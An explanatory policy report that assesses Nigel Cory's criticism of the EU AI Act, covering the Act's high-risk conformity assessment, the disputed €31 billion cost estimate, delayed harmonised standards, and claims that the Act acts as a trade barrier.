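# Nigel Cory's critique of the EU AI Act and restrictive AI regulation

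## Who is Nigel Cory, and what is the law he criticises?

Nigel Cory is a trade policy analyst and former Australian diplomat. Since 2020 he has criticised the European Union's approach to regulating artificial intelligence, which requires firms to check certain AI systems, mainly against European technical standards, before selling them. He argues that this approach suits AI badly, came too early and acts as a trade barrier. The plans he objected to became the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which has been in force since August 2024. His most detailed criticism dates from 2020 and concerns a policy paper, so only some of it applies to the final law.

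### Career and employers

Cory's degrees are in public policy and international business. He joined Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade in 2006, according to *Nigel Cory*, a biography published by his current employer, Crowell Global Advisors. He served at the embassy in Malaysia, worked on G20 economic issues and advised the foreign minister's office. His last posting was in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, as deputy director of a joint US-Australian reconstruction team. He then moved into Washington think tanks, and was associate director for trade policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) from 2015 to 2024.

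ITIF studies technology policy and calls itself non-profit and non-partisan. Its Center for Data Innovation covers data and AI, and has published some of Cory's articles. Critics have questioned the independence of both organisations. In July 2021 the Center published a report, not written by Cory, estimating that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) treated that estimate as the work of large technology firms. It cited ITIF's board, whose members included government affairs and public policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm.

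The board of Cory's employer included people whose job was to deal with governments for companies the Act would regulate. That is good evidence of an interest, but weaker evidence about any particular argument. The article has no figures on who pays for ITIF's work, and it calls the Center's arithmetic cherry-picked without pointing to an error. A "non-partisan" think tank can still favour an industry. Cory has not always taken the companies' side, though. In May 2024 he urged Congress to look at the evidence for blocking pirate websites and to forget the Stop Online Piracy Act, a failed bill that Google and Facebook had fought more than a decade earlier.

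Since August 2024, Cory has had a more direct commercial interest, because he works for a firm that sells advice on the subject he writes about. That month he joined Crowell & Moring International, an advisory firm tied to the law firm Crowell & Moring and now listed in his biography as Crowell Global Advisors. Crowell & Moring (2024) described the advisory firm's business as government relations and public affairs, including market access, coalition building and advocacy for clients. In the same announcement, Cory said he knew "the kind of counsel that companies need to help shape the business environment".

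### His texts on AI regulation

The central text is ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020), which ITIF filed as an institution and which is attributed to Cory. It responds to the white paper on AI that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 19 February 2020 (Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020, *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*). ITIF's reply was much less friendly than that submission, in which Cambridge researchers welcomed the Commission's effort. Cory's colleague Eline Chivot wrote a separate reply for the Center for Data Innovation, *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the White Paper* (2020), which is easy to confuse with ITIF's. She also objected to testing AI before sale, but her wording and recommendations are her own.

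Cory wrote about EU standards policy before he wrote about AI standards. His report *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022), published by ITIF, dealt mostly with telecommunications and radio equipment. In its press release, ITIF's *The EU Is Creating Exclusionary Technical Standards in a Protectionist Bid* (2022), he said that Europe had "taken a major protectionist turn on tech standards". He extended the charge to AI standards in February 2023 with *The EU’s Approach to AI Standards Is Protectionist*, for which the Center for Data Innovation lists Patrick Grady as co-author. Later that month, ITIF published *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023). It closely resembles the earlier article and includes the same comparison with Japan's failed local standards, but Cory's authorship is unconfirmed, so it is safer to attribute its claims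 to ITIF.

His later texts criticise other policies. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) concern a US plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. ITIF's biography page, *Nigel Cory*, lists the comments among his publications. He alone signed *Written Testimony of Nigel Cory* (2026), prepared for the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. The Center published his *Japan’s Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment* almost two years after he left ITIF. ITIF's *Hodan Omaar*, the page of a former policy manager there, also lists the article, which makes her the co-author.

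| Date | Text | Byline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2020 | ITIF submission | Filed by ITIF, attributed to Cory | The Commission's white paper on AI |
| 6 February 2023 | Cory article | Cory and Patrick Grady | Standards for the proposed AI Act |
| 24 February 2023 | ITIF article | Unconfirmed | "Common specifications" in EU laws, including the AI Act |
| 29 April 2024 | ITIF comments | Cory | US reporting rules for cloud providers |
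| 13 January 2026 | Cory testimony | Cory | Foreign barriers to US digital trade |
| 26 April 2026 | Cory article | Cory and Hodan Omaar | Japan's draft code on AI and intellectual property |

Little of Cory's writing is about AI. Of the twelve recent publications on his ITIF page, only the Japan article is mainly about it. The rest cover topics such as data transfers, cloud security, quantum standards, chip architecture and online piracy. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Four Key Moments* (2026), a summary of the January hearing, accurately describes him as a "digital trade expert". His opening statement at the hearing mentions the AI Act once, in a list of EU laws that he thinks other governments copy.

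Everything Cory wrote at length about EU rules for AI addressed a white paper or a draft. The two texts from 2026 in the table came after the Act took effect, but neither goes through its provisions.

### How the Act sorts AI

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst trace the core of the law to Europe's product safety regime, which also governs toys and medical devices. Under that regime, legislators write general requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, and manufacturers show that a product complies before putting it on the market. The AI Act applies the same approach to software, with duties that depend mostly on what an AI system is for.

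Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities to cause them harm, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's third annex, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education, migration and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside testing under EU safety law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product.

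Under separate transparency duties, a chatbot's developer must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. The Act places almost no new obligations on most other software, such as spam filters or AI in video games.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include large language models. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Kaminski and Selbst point out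 that legislators drafted this chapter later and that it departs from the product safety framework. A language model needs no certificate of conformity before release. Cory's 2020 objections to testing before sale therefore do not apply to this chapter, which had no counterpart in the white paper.

### A CV-screening tool on its way to market

Under the Act, a company that builds software to read job applications and rank the candidates is a provider, and an employer who uses the software is a deployer.

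The provider first has to classify its product. Annex III lists systems that analyse and filter job applications, so the tool is presumed to be high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into folders. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and scoring applicants on their abilities and work history is profiling.

The requirements themselves are in Articles 8 to 15. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, train and test it on suitable data, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must also give employers instructions, design the tool so that a human can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is deliberately loose. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls risk management the backbone of the other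 duties, because providers use it to work out what "effective" oversight or "appropriate" data means for their own product. For example, the Act sets no numerical limit on how far the tool's success rates for men and women may differ.

Standards should fill in much of that detail. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to supply the technical detail of a law. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the Commission assesses a finished standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, after which the standard confers a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a standard on data quality, for example, need not separately prove that it meets the legal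 requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

The Act lets providers demonstrate compliance without following harmonised standards, though this is more expensive and less certain, and most firms will probably use the standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the law as stricter than it is when they write that it will require providers to test products against them. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements and carry the same presumption of conformity. Private committees therefore have a great deal of influence over what the law requires, and Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior of technical standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards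 for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, add that AI is unusually hard to standardise, partly because its behaviour is probabilistic and methods for evaluating it are immature.

Then the provider carries out the conformity assessment, an "ex ante" check, meaning one done before sale, that the product meets the law's requirements. For some products the assessor is a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to do these assessments as a third party. Cory emphasises these bodies in his 2020 submission. Under Article 43, however, providers of hiring software such as the CV tool assess themselves. They verify their own quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that development and later monitoring match what the documents describe. The same applies to nearly every purpose in the third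 annex. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even their providers can use self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Notified bodies matter most for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already needed them.

After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (the label that lets a product be sold throughout the EU) and registers the tool in a public EU database. The provider can then start selling it. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

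After the sale, the provider must still monitor the tool's performance, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which matters for software that continues to learn. The employer must assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and can complain to a national authority. But Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act contains no individual right of redress, so a discrimination claim would have to rest on other laws.

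### When the duties apply

The Act's duties start in stages, and the EU has already delayed some of them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the harmonised standards were not ready.

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
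|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of purposes, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

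The high-risk duties will apply to the CV-screening tool from 2 December 2027. A version already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. So as of December 2026, no provider of hiring software has had to complete the procedure that Cory began criticising in 2020.

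## How hard and how costly is it to comply with the Act?

In his 2020 submission, Cory argued that the EU's way of checking physical goods would not work for AI. Several of his objections were sound, although the final Act avoids some of them. He gave no estimate of the law's total cost. The figure most people quote, €31 billion over five years, comes from his colleague Benjamin Mueller and is much too high.

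### Why toys are easier to test than AI

In the submission, ITIF objected that the result of a test before sale can soon be out of date because AI systems keep changing. Developers retrain and update them, and some keep learning after release. By contrast, a toy stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a laboratory can test one sample for toxic paint and the result holds for every copy.

There is also no agreed measure of bias or social harm, whereas a laboratory knows what to measure in paint. For example, a hiring tool could shortlist equal shares of men and women but still reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, so whether it counts as biased depends on which comparison the tester picks.

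Cory also doubted that notified bodies had the skills or the numbers to assess AI. He thought that one set of rules for every sector would fit poorly with the existing rules and regulators in sectors such as medicine. However, he accepted in the submission that governments might have a role in designing or approving tests for certain uses of AI.

Research for the Commission supports much of this. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reported that qualified notified bodies were "in extremely short supply" and that exhaustive testing of software was thought impossible. One of their cost estimates allowed €10,000 for testing a product, but experts at their workshop would not endorse that figure because there were no common procedures for testing AI and the real cost might be higher.

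The workshop also pointed to a way around the snapshot problem. An assessor can audit the company's quality management system instead of examining a specimen of the product. This system is the company's documented procedures for designing, checking and updating what it sells. Of the 11 participants who answered a survey, five preferred the audit and none chose the specimen test. Some said the audit works better when products are updated often.

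### The medical-device comparison

Cory's main example was the EU's reform of its medical-device law, which tightened the rules for devices and diagnostic tests. ITIF argued that there were not enough standards or testing capacity within the EU to support the new rules. According to the submission, only 27 percent of 230 manufacturers expected to comply fully.

A shortage of assessors shows that the EU was slow to build testing capacity, but testing medical software could still work. The 27 percent figure measures what firms expected, not how many complied. The comparison with medical devices also fits some parts of the AI Act much better than others, because many medical devices need assessment by a notified body and most hiring software does not.

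The prediction was a good one, however. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators themselves attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and the slow creation of national assessment arrangements.

Cory preferred the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2019 the agency had proposed letting makers of medical software that learns describe expected changes in advance, then make them without a new review each time, provided they monitored the software's performance. The FDA would still have reviewed the first version before sale. Cory's disagreement with Brussels was therefore about how to design an advance check as well as whether to have one.

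### What the final Act changed

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the Act's exemption for changes planned in advance, which works much like the FDA's proposal. This exemption and the duty to monitor a product after sale together answer much of the snapshot objection.

Unplanned changes are harder to handle because substantial ones still require a new assessment, and a firm that builds on another company's model may not know what the next update will change. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, but it exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that firms working on high-risk systems struggle to get compliance information, particularly when they use open-source models.

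The shortage of notified bodies matters less than Cory feared, because providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight high-risk categories in Annex III. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to these categories, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

The objection still has force for biometric systems and regulated products, and late standards strengthen it. Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if harmonised standards or common specifications are available. Some manufacturers can avoid a third-party check under their sector's law by following standards, but only if they have also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. Without these, more firms must wait for the same few assessors. The Omnibus offers some relief by letting bodies already approved under product law assess AI under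 certain conditions. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and can use a single application where the product law provides for one.

Providers who assess their own systems must decide what counts as bias, because there is no agreed measure of it. The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, must decide how large a difference in results between men and women is acceptable, and may have to defend that decision to an authority years later. A good standard would help, but the choice is partly political, so a technical committee cannot settle it by measurement alone.

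### Two laws for one product

Legislators have conceded more on overlapping rules than on any of Cory's other complaints. Under the original Act, makers of medical devices, radio equipment and machinery had to follow both the Act and their own sector's law. For products such as aircraft, lawmakers would instead write AI requirements into the sector's law.

The Omnibus moved machinery into the second group. According to *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, this saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. That is hard to believe, because Renda and colleagues' highest first-year estimate for a 100-person company starting from nothing was about €401,000 for the whole process, not just the duplicated part. The Commission must also add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by August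 2028, so manufacturers avoid a second procedure but still have to do most of the underlying work.

Medical devices stayed under both the AI Act and medical-device law. The trade body MedTech Europe had wanted a single route through medical-device law and expressed its disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where sector rules already give equal protection, so that the matching AI duties can be limited. Companies can also include the AI requirements in their existing quality management systems.

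The EU did not move all the products because, its legislators argued, the AI Act deals with risks that product law may miss, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. *responding to criticisms of the Annex I merger* (2026), by the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, lists certification companies, civil society groups, trade unions and parts of the Commission as opponents of moving them all. A simpler system would take business from certification companies and save DIGITALEUROPE's members money, so both have a financial interest in the outcome.

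### Where the €31 billion comes from

Mueller (2021) forecast in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives a yearly cost of €10.9 billion by 2025.

The calculation starts from the study by Renda and colleagues. They imagined an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting each of the five requirements in the Commission's white paper. The estimates ranged from €2,763 for training data to €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, and totaled €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

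Mueller then seems to have applied that 17 percent to all the AI investment expected in Europe. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung reconstruct the calculation this way in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study. They are partly guessing, but the arithmetic fits. A cost of €10.9 billion is 17 percent of about €64 billion, and working backwards from the original study's totals gives about €66 billion of AI investment in 2025.

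This is wrong in two major ways. The 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which the study estimated at 10 percent of all systems and the Commission at 5 to 15 percent. The full 17 percent also applies only to companies that do none of the required work already, and most developers check whether their product is accurate even when no law requires it. Renda and colleagues cut their 2025 estimate by around 36 percent to account for such existing practice and for learning over time.

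The first correction alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion. With both corrections, the study's yearly figures add up to €2.4 billion. Adding the cost of conformity assessment brings the total to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's estimate.

| Forecast cost to the EU economy | In 2025 | 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller | €10.9 billion | €31 billion |
| Renda and colleagues, requirements only | €0.7 billion | €2.4 billion |
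| Renda and colleagues, with conformity assessment | €1.5 billion | €4.4 billion |

Mueller also counted whole sectors as high-risk, including education, finance and health, which together made up about 35 percent of the economy by value. The Act instead classifies particular uses within a sector, so software that grades students is high-risk but a school's timetabling software is not.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) quotes Mueller's answer that the debate depends on what fraction of AI systems count as high-risk. This is true, but it doesn't justify the estimate. Raising the share from 10 to 15 percent would raise the cost by half. For the cost to reach €31 billion, practically every AI system in Europe would have to be high-risk, and its developer would have to be starting compliance from scratch.

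CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, so its reply is not neutral. Laurer, Renda and Yeung did concede that the real cost could be higher or lower than their estimate. Haataja and Bryson, who looked at costs for individual organisations, criticised both the Commission's analysis and the Center's.

The CEPS total of €4.4 billion is a rough guide at best, because some of the assumptions and omissions behind it lower the figure and others raise it. The researchers valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted thought too low for AI specialists. They left out legal advice, consultants and the cost of reaching the market late. However, they used the highest forecasts of AI investment. The EU's coordinated plan on AI aimed for €20 billion a year by 2030, less than a third of what the calculation implies for 2025, although definitions of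 AI investment vary. The researchers also assumed that every high-risk system would go through third-party examination, which the final Act does not require.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total lower still, at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, plus another 2 to 5 percent for verification. According to the article that quoted Mueller, Commission staff left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already had them. Leaving out that cost may be reasonable for a large medical-device maker, but it is much less so for a start-up selling its first hiring tool.

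### What one company might pay

Mueller's estimate for a small business, up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, is better supported. CEPS objected that its study gave different numbers: €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and certify a product, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. But in that study, Renda and colleagues add these together for a company with 100 employees and no existing system, and Mueller's figure is the top of their first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450.

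The top of the range is still a poor guide to what most companies would pay. A firm that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front, and any firm can spread much of the expense over later products. When Mueller warns that compliance would take about 40 percent of a small company's profits, he is comparing a mostly one-off cost with a single year's earnings.

The figures also include fees for outside auditors, whom a company does not need if it assesses its own hiring software. Without those fees, the study's numbers come to roughly €125,000 to €225,000 up front for a 100-person firm with no existing system, and €62,400 a year afterwards for the salary of one employee to run it. An established software company can afford that, but it could easily stop a start-up with a handful of staff. Fixed costs do not shrink much with the size of the firm. For a firm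 with 50 employees, the study's first-year total, including outside audits, is still €216,000 to €319,000.

The Omnibus should lower these amounts. It extends a simplified quality management option from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, which are also due to get a shorter form for technical documentation.

More recent estimates mostly concern time or come from lobbyists. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to apply a single technical standard. About 35 standards were planned at the time. Not every provider will need all 35, but a small firm could hardly have applied even a few between their publication and the original deadline of August 2026. Delaying the deadline to December 2027 was sensible.

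The figure of €31 billion still appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an op-ed by DIGITALEUROPE's director general. If this is Mueller's number, it was almost five years old when the op-ed appeared, and the period it covered had already ended without anyone having to comply with the high-risk rules.

### Has the Act slowed European innovation?

All the cost figures above are forecasts, and so is Mueller's claim that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. He derived that claim from his estimate of compliance costs, which wrongly covered all AI, so the predicted fall in investment is unreliable too.

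Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems because of the extra costs. This is a plausible reaction, especially from small firms, and it would not show up in a total of compliance spending, because a company that abandons a product spends nothing on compliance. But the interviewees were describing what they might do under a law that nobody had yet written.

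Comparing Europe with the United States and China cannot settle how burdensome the Act is. ITIF described Europe as already third in the AI race in 2020, four years before the Act took effect, so the Act did not create the gap. Cory partly blamed earlier regulation, citing the EU's data protection law. But in describing China's success, he emphasised a protected home market and extensive government support, neither of which supports the case for light regulation.

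European AI companies are also at a disadvantage because they have less venture capital and computing power than American ones and sell into 27 countries with different languages and laws. The Act might help with the differing laws. The European Commission argued that without a common law, national governments would write their own AI rules and split the market further. It also expected that more trust in AI would help small companies more than large ones, which can rely on their brands. Neither these benefits nor the losses Mueller predicted have been measured.

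Investors look ahead, so the Act could already be affecting decisions about products that need not comply until December 2027. Uncertainty over standards and dates may be causing some of the damage. A fair test would compare investment in high-risk uses, such as hiring software, with investment in AI that the Act barely regulates, in both Europe and the United States. If the Act is the problem, investment in high-risk uses should fall behind investment in other AI in Europe but not in the United States. A shortage of capital or computing power would hurt both kinds of AI.

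## Does the Act put foreign firms at a disadvantage?

Cory objects to compliance costs largely because foreign firms must pay them before they can sell in Europe. He calls the EU's approach a non-tariff barrier, meaning a rule or procedure, other than a customs duty, that makes a market harder to enter. The Act fits that definition, but it mostly keeps out small firms, wherever they come from, and the evidence that the EU designed it to disadvantage foreign firms is weak.

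### How a fixed cost keeps small exporters out

A trade barrier can reduce exports by keeping some firms out of the market (the extensive margin) and by causing others to sell less (the intensive margin). A one-off cost mainly keeps firms out, while a cost incurred on every sale mainly reduces how much exporters sell.

Suppose two American companies make CV-screening software (all numbers are invented). Each would have to spend €200,000 to get its product ready for the EU and €20,000 a year to keep it compliant, or €300,000 over five years. Before those costs, each European customer brings in a profit of €1,000 a year. The larger company expects 2,000 customers and a profit of €10 million over the five years, so it enters the EU market and spends 3 percent of that profit on compliance. The smaller one expects 50 customers and a profit of €250,000, so it doesn't enter the EU market because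 it would lose €50,000.

There might also be a cost of €200 a year for each customer, perhaps for helping employers oversee the tool. If the larger company raises its price to cover this and 100 customers leave, it loses 5 percent of its European customers, which is a loss at the intensive margin.

A French start-up with 50 European customers faces the same compliance costs and can't recover them either. It is arguably worse off, since it has no American home market to rely on. However, the American firm may have to meet different requirements at home, and so pay for compliance twice. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, which a European provider doesn't have to do.

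ITIF's 2020 submission supported the trade argument with research linking standards and testing requirements to lower exports, but that research concerns goods such as textiles and food. A food exporter may have to pay for inspections of each shipment, and its goods can spoil while they wait. Software costs almost nothing to deliver once the provider has finished its assessment. Such requirements probably reduce AI exports too, but the percentages found for goods don't apply to AI.

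In *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership*, his written testimony to Congress, Cory (2026) makes a version of the argument that suits software better. Digital products have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, so their makers depend on selling the same product in many countries. Every market they lose leaves less revenue for research. According to the House Ways and Means Committee, he told the hearing that digital trade barriers are "a tax on scale".

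Cory's figures show how much American firms have at stake, but they do not measure how much any barrier has cost them. The United States exported $730 billion of digitally delivered services in 2024, well over half of its services exports. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together spent $229 billion on research and development in the year to April 2024. Companies of that size will not cut research because the paperwork for a hiring tool costs €300,000. The argument is much stronger for start-ups, which Cory also mentions.

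### What trade law allows

The main international rules on this subject are in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. It lets governments regulate products for purposes such as health and safety. But they must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones, restrict trade no more than necessary, and base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

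The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a medical device that contains AI. Hiring software that an employer uses over the internet may instead count as a service, and the WTO's rules on technical standards for services are looser. This uncertainty weakens any claim that the whole Act breaks the agreement.

The EU answers the charge of discrimination by saying that the same duties apply to everyone. Recital 21 of the Act states that the rules should apply to providers without discrimination, whether they are established in the EU or elsewhere. That answers a charge of open discrimination, but a rule can be identical on paper and still burden imports more than local products without good reason. In his more specific complaints, Cory tries to show that this is happening.

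### Testing inside the EU

In 2020 ITIF objected that the bodies testing AI would have to be in the EU unless a mutual recognition agreement applied, meaning a treaty in which two governments accept each other's test results. This is still broadly true. The European Commission's *Article 39* lets a testing body from outside the EU do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. Without such an agreement, even an excellent laboratory in Boston cannot certify an AI medical device for the European market.

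Recital 127 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* page, is more generous. It cites the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement and favours mutual recognition of results from competent bodies, wherever they are. But a recital only explains a law and creates no right to have a certificate accepted. The WTO agreement adds little support for Cory's case. It requires members to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equally reliable, and it encourages recognition agreements without making them mandatory.

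Cory described the rule correctly, and it is probably legal, but it affects fewer companies than he expected in 2020. For example, a company that assesses its own hiring software can do so in Ohio.

### European standards and international ones

In their 2023 article, Cory and Patrick Grady wrote that the Act would "oblige" companies to comply with technical standards that did not yet exist. The final Act makes following the standards optional, though most providers will probably follow them anyway. The important question for a foreign firm is how far those standards differ from the international ones it may already use.

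ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI, differs from the Act on at least one important point, the meaning of "risk". The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had considered whether the standard could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because of this difference and because the two texts have different aims. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well, by protecting its revenue and reputation, and still sell a tool that treats applicants badly.

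A firm that already holds an ISO certificate has more work to do before it can sell in the EU, which is the duplication Cory worries about. But a German firm with the same certificate has the same extra work. The Commission's reason also fits the WTO agreement's exception for inappropriate standards fairly well. ITIF wrote in February 2023 that the EU and its members "are now violating their commitment" to open and voluntary standards, but it did not discuss that exception.

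### Common specifications

ITIF directed that accusation mainly at common specifications, which the Commission can write itself when standards are missing. It predicted that these would be mandatory, that officials could write them in private with participants they chose, and that the EU could use them to override international standards. It also suggested that the Commission could bring this about by setting the standards bodies an impossible deadline and stepping in when they missed it.

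The final rules are much tighter than that. According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first ask for a harmonised standard. It can then act only if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, or produce something that does not fit the request or protects fundamental rights too weakly, and if it has no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable period. It must also consult an advisory forum and put the text to a committee of member states. A provider may use a different technical solution if it can justify that it is at least as good. Once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements, the Commission must repeal its own version.

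ITIF had complained that the Commission never confirmed that common specifications were a last resort. Article 41 comes close to confirming this, but two of ITIF's worries remain. The article does not require the Commission to try international standards first, and a missed deadline is one of the grounds for adopting common specifications.

The standards bodies have since missed their deadline, which gave the EU an opportunity to use common specifications against foreign companies, as ITIF feared. As of February 2026, it had not done so. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gap, though it would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. If the EU were determined to use common specifications against foreign companies, it would hardly have postponed the high-risk duties instead.

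### Source code

Cory has long objected to governments requiring companies to disclose source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, to sell in their market. A company that hands over its code risks a leak to a competitor. ITIF raised this risk in 2020, when nobody knew what a European test of an AI system would involve.

The Act requires companies to disclose source code only in limited cases. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can demand a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. It must also have already tried testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The authority must keep what it sees confidential. The WTO agreement similarly limits requests for information to what is needed for an assessment and protects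 commercial secrets.

Without this power, a provider could cite trade secrets to avoid answering any question about a discriminatory system. A company could still object to any access, especially if it does not trust a particular authority. The United States accepts the same trade-off in its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which generally bans forced disclosure of source code but lets regulators demand it for a specific investigation.

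### The standards that came too late

The Commission's draft request gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 January 2025 to produce standards for the Act in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. In their article, Cory and Grady called this unworkable because the organisations would have about two years to gather experts, identify useful existing standards, write the missing ones, have them checked against the request and adopt them. They also predicted that leaving out global experts would make the standards worse, and said some of the goals were impossible to measure.

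Cory and Grady were right about the deadline for the Act's harmonised standards. In February 2025, just after it would have expired, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In a reply that the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) dates to 12 February 2026, the Commission was still "concerned by the delay". It had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the Act. Cory and Grady had feared that the committee would meet the deadline by rushing out bad standards, but it missed the deadline, and the EU later gave companies the longer period that Cory and Grady had asked for.

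Their point about measurement is partly right. They accepted that lawmakers had dropped some impossible demands, such as "error-free" data, but thought nobody knew the technical steps for making an AI system respect health and fundamental rights. This goes too far for health, because makers of medical devices have tested for harm to patients for decades. Respect for fundamental rights is harder to test. The Commission will check each standard against a list of requirements that includes reproducible tests and objective proof of compliance, which are difficult to supply while nobody agrees on how to measure bias.

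### Who writes the standards?

Cory and Grady thought the EU was shutting foreigners out of its work on AI standards. The Commission gave that work to CEN and CENELEC alone, although experts at two international bodies, ISO and IEC, had worked jointly on AI standards since 2019. It also passed over ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, because of what the article calls "accusations of non-European influence". Cory considers such bodies valuable precisely because American and other foreign experts take part in them.

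Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying, makes the opposite complaint. In 2025 it told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee writing the AI standards, and that big technology firms in particular had too many seats. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants reveal their clients.

Both complaints can be partly true. Experts join the committee through national standards bodies, so a large American company with a European subsidiary can get its staff appointed, but a small Toronto software firm with no European office cannot. If so, the process puts small firms at a disadvantage much more than foreign ones, as the fixed costs do.

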